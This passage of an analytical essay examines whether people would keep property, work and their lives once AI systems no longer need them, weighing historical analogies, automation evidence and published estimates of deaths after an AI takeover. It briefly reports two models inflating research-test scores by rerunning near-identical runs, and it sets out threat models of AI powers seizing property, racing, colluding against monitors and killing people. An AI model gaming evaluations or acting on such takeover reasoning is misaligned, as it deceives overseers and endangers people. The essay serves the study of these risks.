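His main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. In his view, they don't mainly because nobody in the country would then feel secure enough to invest. He also points to Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories. He says in Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the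 grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also in a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause.

The Bolsheviks took property from people who were producing things, and production fell. Filan objects that this tells us little about taking property from people who produce nothing. AIs could take property only from people who do no useful work, and everyone who does some could go on investing.

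Assadi replies that no AI could count on staying safe. Assadi considers three kinds of AI: weak ones, better ones and the best. The weak ones are useful now but will one day be obsolete, and by then they will own savings. If the rule is that other AIs may kill the useless and take what they have, the weak AIs can see that their turn will come. They have a reason to oppose the rule for much the same reason that young workers support pensions, except that they expect to become obsolete rather than old. The best AIs have no such fear, but even they would suffer if the others refused to work for them.

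The reply assumes that AIs keep improving after people become useless, that old systems survive as separate owners instead of upgrading themselves, and that they would take the fate of people as a warning. Filan tests the last assumption by asking why people eat pigs. If mistreating a weaker species set a dangerous precedent, people who expect more capable AIs should be giving up meat. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than others, but that most are not. Assadi answers that pigs cannot take part in a system of mutual respect for property, and that most people have never thought about AIs judging their conduct.

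### Settlers who respected one another's titles

American history provides a more direct objection, because the colonists who took Indigenous land were careful about property among themselves. Park, in *The History Wars and Property Law*, describes how they set up land surveys, a comprehensive registry of titles and easy mortgage foreclosure, while treating land as valuable only once white people possessed it. Singer, a legal scholar, notes that non-Indian owners in the United States cannot trace their titles to a just origin. The colonial powers took some of the land just by passing a law that transferred it. Americans still bought, sold and borrowed against land with confidence. Slave owners likewise had secure property under a law that let them own people.

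In England, Henry VIII closed about 800 monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land. Monks who had lived partly on rents were in much the position that Assadi imagines for people. Landowners kept investing, and many bought the monastic land. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, the buyers kept their estates. Many former monks did receive pensions.

Assadi responds to the American case by arguing that taking all the land was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native nations to take up intensive farming, after which they would need much less land and give up the rest. The Cherokee were doing this when Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with them and sent them to Oklahoma. Other Native nations learned that American promises were worthless, and the wars that followed were longer and more expensive.

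This is a real disadvantage, but it came from nations that expected to be next, while white landowners had little to fear. The Cherokee case also weakens Assadi's suggestion that people would be safe if they and AIs had shared a legal system from the start. The Cherokee had treaties, a written constitution and a favourable Supreme Court ruling in 1832, and still lost their land. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers the rational one, would have left them only a small part of it.

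Assadi argues that conquerors seldom take everything. For example, some Mongols wanted to kill the people of northern China and turn the farms into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them that taxing the farmers would be better. He also told Filan that Spain turned Aztec royalty into nobles because that made Mexico easier to govern. Both conquerors spared people for what they could get from them, so these cases are poor evidence about how conquerors treat people who are of no use to them. Assadi grants that the colonists' destruction of Aboriginal society in Tasmania may have been selfishly rational, but he thinks that case is unusual because the gap in technology was enormous and the two sides had never shared any law.

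His best reply is that a world with many kinds of AI, some of them working closely with people, might lack the obvious boundary that white settlers relied on. Settlers could see at a glance who belonged to their group and did not expect to lose that status. Assadi warns that people could create such a boundary by denying rights to every AI, which would give all AIs a common grievance. But humans would still be an easy group to single out, and AIs worried about their own retirement could agree to protect every obsolete machine without protecting any people.

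### Losing property without theft

Owners can also lose their property under a legal order that respects every title. Suppose a woman owns a plot that would earn an AI company 100 a year, while she gets only 20 from it. If every owner had to pay a tax of 30 percent of what their land could earn, she would owe 30 a year and would have to sell. When the United States divided reservations into private plots after 1887, many Native owners lost theirs through sales, some of them forced by unpaid taxes. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, though the government's sale of "surplus" land accounted for much of the loss.

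Salib and Goldstein consider a similar danger to AIs, which could own property without having a vote. They think governments would not tax AIs into poverty, because a country that did so would lose the benefits of their business, just as it would if it overtaxed foreign companies and immigrants, who also lack votes. People who did no work and had no vote would not have this protection.

*On Owning Galaxies* makes the general objection that if you own a great deal and somebody else has much more power, "you are probably going to lose it". That is too sweeping, since elderly shareholders keep their savings although any police force could take them, and Assadi points out that Amazon does not rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach. But the police answer to a government that has its own reasons to protect shareholders, and Amazon does not command the police or write the law, whereas an AI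 power would do both.

### Protection without human rulers

The property argument depends on there being many owners who fear one another, so it fails under a single AI power that owns everything. Assadi acknowledges this and adds that it would also fail if AIs could coordinate perfectly. The argument applies best to a peaceful coalition of AI powers with a common law and many AIs of different abilities, none of them sure of its future. It doesn't depend on rival states being at war, and such states often seize property from one another's subjects.

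Having many AIs would also create a risk. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, and that once one has done so the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would seize property is about 63 percent. The others might punish the offender to protect the system, as Assadi thinks the United States should have punished settlers who invaded Cherokee land. They would be more likely to punish it if they expected to become useless one day, or if they cared about the victims. Assadi guesses that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction is 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

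Votes and family ties protect people only under human rulers. AIs that feared becoming useless themselves might support people whose work is not needed, but only if they counted people as members of the same system, as Kuwait counts its citizens but not the Bidoon. Moral concern could protect people under one AI power or several, even if they owned nothing. Assadi told Filan that Anthropic's model Claude already has something like the love for humans that people have for dogs, though he expects the values of AIs to drift as new systems replace old ones. Dogs with kind owners live well without working, but they have no say in where they live or whether they breed.

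## How completely AI systems could stop needing people

Most of the comparisons so far assume that an AI power gets nothing it wants from people. No AI system is in that position yet, and AI systems might take control well before reaching it. How people fared in the meantime would depend on what work the AIs still needed from them, and for how long.

### Two accounts of how the need could end

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people mainly because they needed people to run. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the paper argues that the reliance on human work matters more, and that we overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up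 about 70 percent. If AIs did the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

In the milder of two possible outcomes, people would stay rich through shares or state payments but lose their influence over where the economy goes. In the worse one, AIs would outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not afford necessities. A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

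*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, starts from the record of oil states. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then lay people off from the bottom up, until a few companies have no human employees. Governments would rely on corporate taxes, which provided 11.5 percent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, and would lose their financial reason to pay for schools and welfare. Rivalry between states would make this worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that did not. Drago and Laine think people can still prevent this, partly by developing technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

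Both accounts begin with governments and companies that people run. Those people could still change course, for example by taxing AIs directly. Using a simple model, Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* finds that the best tax on the capital of autonomous AI systems would be around 4 percent a year. People under a misaligned AI power would have no government of their own to collect it. However, an AI power that seized control early might need people more than a human government would after decades of automating.

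### Research and office work

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed measuring how much an industry needs people by asking how far output would fall if everyone working in it disappeared. In farming it would fall by 100 percent, because tractors need drivers. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce something without people, however little. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. An AI power beyond adequacy but short of supremacy could survive killing its human workers, but it would produce less.

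Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may have reached it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. They also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

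In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project alone. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training models, and compared the results with a technique from a human paper that neither model had seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains. Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical runs until one scored well by chance. These models already have successors, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast.

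Other office work also still needs people, though AI is improving at it rapidly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks a set of real freelance projects, and the share that the best AI could complete rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in under eight months. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tests use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do an entire job.

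Employers seem to have begun hiring less. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski 2026) estimates American companies' exposure to AI agents from how their share prices move with the agents' use. After a much more capable coding agent was released, companies one standard deviation more exposed than others had 4.73 percent lower growth in job postings over six months. The decline was concentrated in junior jobs, as Drago and Laine predicted. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. The two findings are compatible if, as *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown 2026) suggests, AI is slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

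### Factories, chips and power stations

AI systems cannot sustain themselves through office work alone. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Its robots would have to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house the chips.

Machines are further from doing manual work than from doing research. Data centres, for example, still need electricians, pipefitters and welders to build them, and CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* describes labour as constraining their construction as much as chips and power do. For now, the growth of AI has increased demand for some manual workers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) suggests that manual workers might gain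 for a while at the expense of office workers, because their work may take longer to automate.

Machines can do much of the work in a controlled setting such as a laboratory. *No. 033* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) describes a system that ran DNA experiments through more than 11,000 steps on over 20 types of instrument, while people only restocked the chemicals. Mines and building sites are less orderly than laboratories, so this result may not carry over to them.

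In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots for years, disagree about how long the rest will take. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra mostly blames the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee blames their hands and their reliability, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is a poor substitute for a person. He expects companies to keep using cheap specialised robots for most of a job and people for the rest, such as carrying parts to the robots and repairing them.

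Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. But chips also need materials from all over the world, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 percent of the work, that person has to be at the mine.

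Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years. He bases this partly on delivery robots and driverless taxis, which spread slowly even after they worked. Some of that delay came from thin profits and the need for permits. An AI power might ignore both, but it would still have to build the robots and replace their worn-out motors.

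### Fighting, policing and consent

Machines could replace soldiers before they replace mechanics, because durability matters less in war. An attack drone only has to work once. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, although people have built, launched and usually steered them.

Soldiers and police have restrained governments by refusing orders, and automated weapons and surveillance would also weaken that restraint. Watching people is easier to automate than arresting them or running a prison, so a government that wanted to keep its prisoners alive would need human police for longer than one that was willing to kill them.

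An AI power would need consent only from people whose work it used, and perhaps little even from them. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could in theory run a society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, though he hopes people would not put up with it. These workers would need little skill, so almost any healthy adult could replace one who refused, and the cameras would show the AI who was working slowly.

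### Armies without workers, factories with them

For a time, AI powers could therefore fight with machines while people still mined their copper and repaired their power lines. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly keep firm control of the world while depending on people for physical work. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. That is around 1 percent of humanity or less, although those workers also need other people to grow their food and treat their illnesses. The AI powers could still need this minority while having no use for billions of other people.

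Olson's reasoning would apply to the minority, since an AI power would want its miners and technicians fed, healthy and safe from bandits. The bargains that European townspeople made with their kings give less reason for hope. These workers could withhold their labour, but their ruler would not need human soldiers to punish them.

When machines do nearly everything, the few tasks that still limit production become very valuable, which could lead to either high pay or forced labour for the people who do them. Economists might expect high pay, and in one simulation that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise for a time before collapsing. But an AI power with an army does not have to pay the market wage. If no other employer would feed a miner, he has hardly any alternative, and the value of his work could lead to forced labour, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

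Rival AI powers would give a human worker an alternative, but they would also give him enemies. Suppose a team of technicians keeps a rival's chip factory running. Luring them away would bring an AI power work worth 100 and do 60 of damage to its rival, which it counts as a gain of 60 in wartime. If luring them takes resources worth 80, the net gain is 80. Killing them does the same damage and takes only 5, for a net gain of 55, so the AI power offers them a better life. If the rival then puts them under guard and getting them out takes 120, the net gain from luring them falls to 40, and the AI power bombs the factory to kill them. The adviser in Qin likewise wanted both to attract farmers from neighbouring states and to ruin those states' harvests.

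Under a single AI power, the technicians would have no rival power to bomb them, but also none to compete for them. Their position would also weaken long before AIs stopped needing them. Cotra notes that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether the remaining workers are replaceable. That uncertainty could protect people, since an AI power that killed them too early might be unable to repair its own power stations. But it could guard against this by keeping only a few million of the eight billion people alive.

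### Could some human work stay worth buying?

*A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that some human jobs would survive even if AIs outperformed people at all mental and physical work. People may always prefer a human priest or singer, for instance, but they would need money of their own to pay for one. Drago and Laine similarly argue that parents would still want human teachers in schools, but perhaps nobody would have a reason to fund them.

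Thompson relies on the argument from comparative advantage, as do Salib and Goldstein. That argument does not require human customers.

| | Research in a day | Crates sorted in a day |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 10 units | 20 |
| One person | 0.01 units | 5 |

The machine does half a unit less research for every crate it sorts. A person who sorted five crates a day would free it to do 2.5 more units of research, so an AI power would gain by paying that person anything up to 2.5 units a day.

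But the person also uses land and energy. Suppose these could run a third of a machine, which would do about 3.3 units of research a day. The AI power then gains by replacing the person, who has lost none of his comparative advantage. If machines become ten times faster at both tasks, his sorting is still worth 2.5 units, but the land and energy he uses are worth 33. In general, a person who can do a fraction h of a machine's work in his best job, and whose land and energy could run s machines, is worth keeping for his work only if

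h > s

Here h is a quarter and s is a third. With the faster machines, h falls to a fortieth.

Solar panels on the land that feeds a person could run a few of today's most powerful AI chips. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and panels on that area would supply very roughly 10 kilowatts on average.

In a market economy, AIs would bid up the price of land and energy until a person's wage no longer covered his food, so nobody would have to evict him. People have what Drago and Laine call a "biologically imposed minimum wage", while AIs can work for whatever it costs to run them. They quote Matthew Barnett's guess of about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and two in three before 2125.

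This reply to comparative advantage assumes that an AI power can turn land and energy into more machines. While chips and robots are scarce, land cleared of farmers might lie idle, so the farmers would be worth keeping for whatever work they could do. Once robots could build and run chip factories without human help, the shortage would end and the AI power would no longer need the people who had been making its chips and robots.

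## Harm from war and competition that does not depend on needing people

In June 1938 the Chinese government flooded part of its own country to slow the invading Japanese army. The Japanese had captured Nanjing six months earlier and were closing in on Zhengzhou, a railway junction from which they could drive south to Wuhan, the temporary capital. Chiang Kai-shek, who led the Nationalist government, ordered his troops to break the dikes of the Yellow River, and they breached them at Huayuankou on 9 June. The river ran southeast across densely farmed plains, and engineers did not return it to its old course until 1947.

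Chiang's commanders expected many deaths. The China Project's *Breaching the Yellow River and the horrors of war* (2023) quotes their view that "the sacrifice will be great" but the country had to bear it to survive. They warned only people who lived close to the breach, because a wider warning might have reached the Japanese. Many farmers put off leaving their fields because the wheat was ripe.

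Nobody counted the flood's dead at the time. Postwar relief statistics reproduced in Muscolino's *Yellow River flood, 1938-47* give 893,303 deaths and 3.9 million displaced people in three provinces. Critics of the 893,303 figure object that its compilers did not explain how they counted bodies. In *The Largest Act of Environmental Warfare in History*, Dutch considers an official total of 844,000 plausible because it implies death rates like those engineers expect when a flood comes without warning. The Chinese researchers Wang Zhibin and Bi Chunfu put the total at 400,000 to 500,000. Estimates of how many drowned at the start range from 30,000 to 89,000, and hunger and disease killed most of the others.

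The flood gained the Nationalists some time, though it is unclear how much. Muscolino says some scholars think it delayed the fall of Wuhan by several months, which allowed the government to move further inland. Dutch thinks it barely delayed the Japanese, who went up the Yangtze instead and took Wuhan in October.

### Why needing people did not save them

By Olson's reasoning, a ruler should protect the people he depends on, but Olson also expected a ruler to plunder a province he thought he might lose. The Nationalists depended on peasants for grain, taxes and military service. But Japan already held part of the plain and was about to take more, and farmers there would soon have been feeding the enemy. According to Muscolino, the Nationalists were prepared to lose both people and resources to deny them to Japan.

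Let V be the value of winning the war and d the amount by which the flood raises the chance of winning. Let P be what the people in its path would yield to their ruler if he kept the province, and h the chance that he will keep it. A ruler who considers nothing else breaks the dikes if

d × V > h × P

Suppose V is 1,000, d is 0.05 and P is 200. If the ruler has one chance in ten of holding the province, he expects to gain 50 from the flood and lose 20, so he goes ahead. If he is sure of holding it, he expects to lose 200, so he leaves the dikes alone. The left side of this inequality reflects the rivalry with Japan, and the right side reflects the ruler's need for his people. An AI power that gets nothing from people has a P of zero, so it would break the dikes for the slightest military advantage unless something else restrained it.

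Governments also flood people's homes for reasons other than rivalry. When the Yangtze rose in 1954, China was at peace and the Communists ruled the whole mainland. Almost 150,000 people died in Hubei province, most of them in rural areas that the government had deliberately flooded to protect cities.

The Nationalists' need for people did affect how they acted after the breach. They blamed Japanese bombs and had film crews stage an attack on the dikes, presumably because they still wanted the peasants' support. They lost much of it anyway, and the Communists recruited heavily among the survivors. In 1942 the river broke through again, and Nationalist commanders called up about 400,000 soldiers and civilians to repair the new dikes. Famine left many labourers too weak for the job, and an official report noted that they worked much better after the harvest, once they could eat their fill.

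Rulers' need for labor also harmed their subjects. Households without a fit man had to hire a substitute to work on the dikes, and some families sold their children to pay the resulting debt. An AI power with digging machines would not have demanded this work, but it would also have had no reason to care whether these families ate.

Warring sides also sometimes protect civilians because each has civilians of its own. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that two sides can agree on limits to a war more easily when they have similar things to protect, such as cities and civilians. He is writing about a war between AIs and humanity, in which the AIs might have neither. People caught between two AI powers could be even worse off. A state that spares enemy cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own, but a power that has no use for the people in its cities would gain nothing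 from this. If two AI powers agreed to spare each other's power stations, people living nearby would be safer, but only incidentally.

### What a month's delay would cost

AI powers could also kill people without fighting, by building industry so fast that Earth became uninhabitable. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI with no concern for people at all would do this even without a rival. It could burn living things for energy, and if it built collectors around the sun, Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligent AI might also build another, which could threaten the first. Soares points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and that many of the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them around.

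The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's post that an AI with no rival would gain so little by killing people that even a very small concern for them could be enough to save them. He guessed that killing them would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, mostly by avoiding a delay of about a month. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on the environment. Soares agrees that how much the AI cares is a separate question, but thinks that making it care even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

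In his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research on deaths after an AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt also expects a delay of less than a month. He estimates that AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could otherwise use in the long run. The fraction is so small because nearly all of those resources are in other galaxies, which the expansion of the universe is slowly carrying out of reach. If that takes about ten billion years, a month is about one 120-billionth of the time available.

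An AI with such a slight concern for people might only keep them alive in a shelter, since that would take fewer resources than preserving the oceans.

An AI loses much more from the delay when it is competing with other AIs. Moving a few days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing, but it can give one of them a much larger share. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

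Suppose two equal AI powers double their industry every month, and that each will end up with a share of everything in proportion to its industry. One of them stops for a month to keep Earth habitable. Its rival doubles in that time, so the first now has one unit out of three. Both then grow at the same rate, and the first is left with a third for good. After a pause that lasts k doublings, its share is

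1/(1 + 2ᵏ)

| Length of pause | Final share with an equal rival | Part of its own resources it gives up | Part it would give up with no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | None | None |
| One month | 1/3 | 33 percent | Less than a billionth |
| Four months | 1/17 | 88 percent | Less than a billionth |

An AI power willing to spend a millionth of its resources on keeping people alive would do so if it ruled alone, but not while racing a rival. Pausing would probably save nobody anyway, because the rival would go on wrecking the same oceans. Greenblatt makes an exception to his argument for this situation, in which several AIs race, cannot coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share by sparing people.

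The example assumes that a temporary lead in industry permanently decides who gets what. If the two powers had already agreed on a border that both could defend, the slower one would lose only a little time. Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he expects one of them to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the race would matter less, and people's survival would depend on whether the winner cared about them at all.

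### Whether slight concern is enough

Greenblatt's argument assumes that an AI with a slight concern for people would devote a small share of its resources to them. A commenter on the forum version of Redwood Research's notes disputes this with an analogy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of his fruit money on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that slightly preferred living people to dead ones might still prefer having the galaxy to keeping people alive.

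Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, has a formal version of this objection. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of α, between 0 and 1, and gives everything else it wants a weight of 1 − α. It could turn all the resources there are into κ units of what it wants. People need a share x of those resources to live as well as they did before AI, and living that well has a value of b. If the AI doesn't need people, it leaves them that share only if α is at least

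κx/(κx + b)

If x is a billionth and b is 1, an AI that could make 1,000 units needs to give people a weight of only about one in a million, while one that could make a trillion units needs to give them a weight of 99.9 percent. The exact figures depend on the units, as Mohseni warns. But if AIs' appetite for resources has no limit and grows with their abilities, the required weight approaches 1 as they become more capable.

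Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of concern, in which an agent sets aside a fraction of whatever it turns out to have. People often care in this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Nobody knows which kind of concern training would give an AI, and the estimates of how many people would die depend heavily on which kind it is.

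### How many people might die

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because of a race. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough. Some AIs might have stronger motives or no wish to expand quickly, so he settles on a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people.

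| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15 percent |
| The takeover itself, if growth does not kill everyone | 5 percent |
| AIs that want people dead, or altered in a way that amounts to death | 4 percent |

These add up to about 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the average share of people who die to half.

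He calls these "low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. In a comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50 percent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, but he later lowered this to perhaps 20 percent.

In a reply to Greenblatt, Levin estimates that an AI takeover would kill around 89 percent of people on average. Levin sees a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. The last group appears to cover futures in which no AI takes over. The 89 percent figure follows if AIs take over in the other 37 percent of futures and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is about 0.89.

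Levin expects few cases in which only some people die, because people would fight back before the oceans boiled and would either stop the AI early or lose. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to protect people until they fail all at once. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents, roughly half of which kill everyone on board.

History has many more middle cases than this comparison suggests. California's Indian population fell by about four fifths, and about 60 percent of the first Soviet prisoners of war died within months. But nobody in California had the means to kill everyone quickly, and Germany began trying to keep its prisoners alive when it wanted their labour. An AI power might be able to kill everyone quickly and might never want human labour.

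Greenblatt also thinks a takeover would probably be deadlier with many rogue AIs, since at least one might gain from something like a pandemic even if the rest would not. One critic in the forum discussion doubts that the number matters much, because any AI still weak enough to fear people would gain by killing them. Greenblatt replies that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could build power gradually.

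He adds that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. His critics say this is because the plotters want subjects to rule over, which AIs would not. He answers that the leaders of a country that depends on mineral exports need very few of its citizens. Another commenter suggests that such leaders avoid massacres because foreign governments would respond with sanctions that stopped the exports. If so, foreign governments are protecting people whom their own rulers don't need.

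### Whether one AI power would protect people from another

Several AI powers might protect people in a similar way, if one of them cared and could pay or threaten the others. A single power that didn't care would leave people with nobody to appeal to. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* supports this with history, arguing that centralised rule has gone together with totalitarianism and even genocide, while institutions that divide power have lasted better. But Hitler and Stalin had powerful rivals abroad, so their record is a better argument for dividing power within a state than for having several states. The essay makes a more relevant point about war, which is that trying to establish a single power could start one, because rivals might strike first to prevent it.

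If there were more AI powers, it would be more likely that at least one wanted to protect people, but also that at least one wanted to harm them. Greenblatt gives a 30 percent chance that an AI taking over would have a large motive to keep people alive, and an 8 percent chance of many deaths because an AI wanted to kill or drastically change people. If these chances applied independently to each of five AI powers, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one wanted to protect people and a 34 percent chance that at least one wanted to harm them. But companies train their AIs on similar data with similar methods, so the powers would probably resemble one another, and adding more would raise both chances by less than this.

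An enemy might also have the easier task, because it may need only one successful attack, while a protector has to keep people safe from every other power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* makes a similar point about conflict in general.

This 2026 paper conjectures that if even one of several AIs has an incentive to confront people, some conflict is unavoidable, because the first to attack could force the others, human or machine, to react.

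Suppose one power wants to protect people and none wants to harm them. In peacetime, the protector could easily compensate an indifferent neighbour for losing a billionth of its resources. In a race, it would have to offer far more, or persuade its rival to pause at the same time. Either deal requires an agreement both sides can trust, and they are racing because they lack one.

A protector that went to war for people's sake might get them killed. A rival that knew how much the protector cared could also threaten people to win concessions. An indifferent power that ruled alone would have no reason to make such threats, because there would be no protector to win concessions from. Greenblatt mentions these threats as one reason an AI might harm people, and thinks the results would probably be worse than death.

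Mohseni adds that AIs that all care somewhat about people may still leave it to one another to help them, since each gets what it wants if any of them helps. Those that help also grow more slowly. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and the first gives up 10 percent of its resources in every round of growth while the second gives up nothing. After twenty rounds, the first has only about 11 percent of their combined resources. Mohseni concludes that a single well-aligned AI is not enough, contrary to a suggestion by Cappelen and colleagues.

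This depends on how much of its resources an AI must give up to support people. An AI that started with half of all resources and gave up only a billionth of its share in each round would still have almost exactly half after twenty rounds. But a fraction that small applies to the distant future. While AI powers are confined to Earth, the land and water that people depend on are a large part of what those powers can compete for. An AI that protected people would therefore be weakest early on, when people most needed it.

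Penalties could stop the selfish AIs from winning. In Mohseni's model, they spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share the other AIs leave to people. If that share is 10 percent, and monitors catch 40 percent of offenders and take half of what those offenders own, the expected penalty is 20 percent and the selfish AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, the selfish ones will not report offenders. Once more than half of the population is selfish, the expected penalty falls below 10 percent and the selfish AIs take over.

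### Peace agreements that leave people out

Peace between AI powers would end the race, but they might make that peace at people's expense. One commenter on Soares's post expects several AIs to divide up the gains from dismantling the biosphere and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another expects rival AIs to work together against people despite their rivalry, and points out that the colonial powers were constantly fighting one another. Native nations in North America benefited for a time from rivalries between empires, but they had warriors whom the empires wanted.

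Thompson is more hopeful, and argues that an AI will take less from people who can move to a rival's territory, because it loses their future output when they go. Mohseni accepts that such competition raises people's share, but only up to the fraction of output that depends on them. People therefore get nothing if AIs can produce just as much without them, and at most 5 percent of the resources if AIs would lose 5 percent of their output, however many AIs compete to attract them.

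*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which a period of peace ends in human extinction. Two AI systems declare themselves the world's government, and the people who accept them defeat those who don't. The survivors live pleasantly for a while, kept calm by entertaining machines. Once the economy no longer needs people, the two systems harvest all living things for fuel and building material. The scenario is not a forecast, but the extinction in it does not depend on conflict between the two systems.

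An agreement between AI powers could protect people just as easily. If both powers in the racing example paused for a month, each would keep its half and lose less than a billionth. But a power that cheated by secretly growing for the whole month would end up with two thirds. If its rival noticed within a day and started growing again, the cheat would get only about 50.6 percent. AI powers at peace would probably want inspections that quick for their own security, so protecting people might add little to what the treaty already required.

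A single member could then get such a clause by asking for it, provided that the others were indifferent and would accept a small favour in return. A member that wanted people dead could offer a similar favour for the opposite clause, and the outcome would depend on which of the two was willing to offer more.
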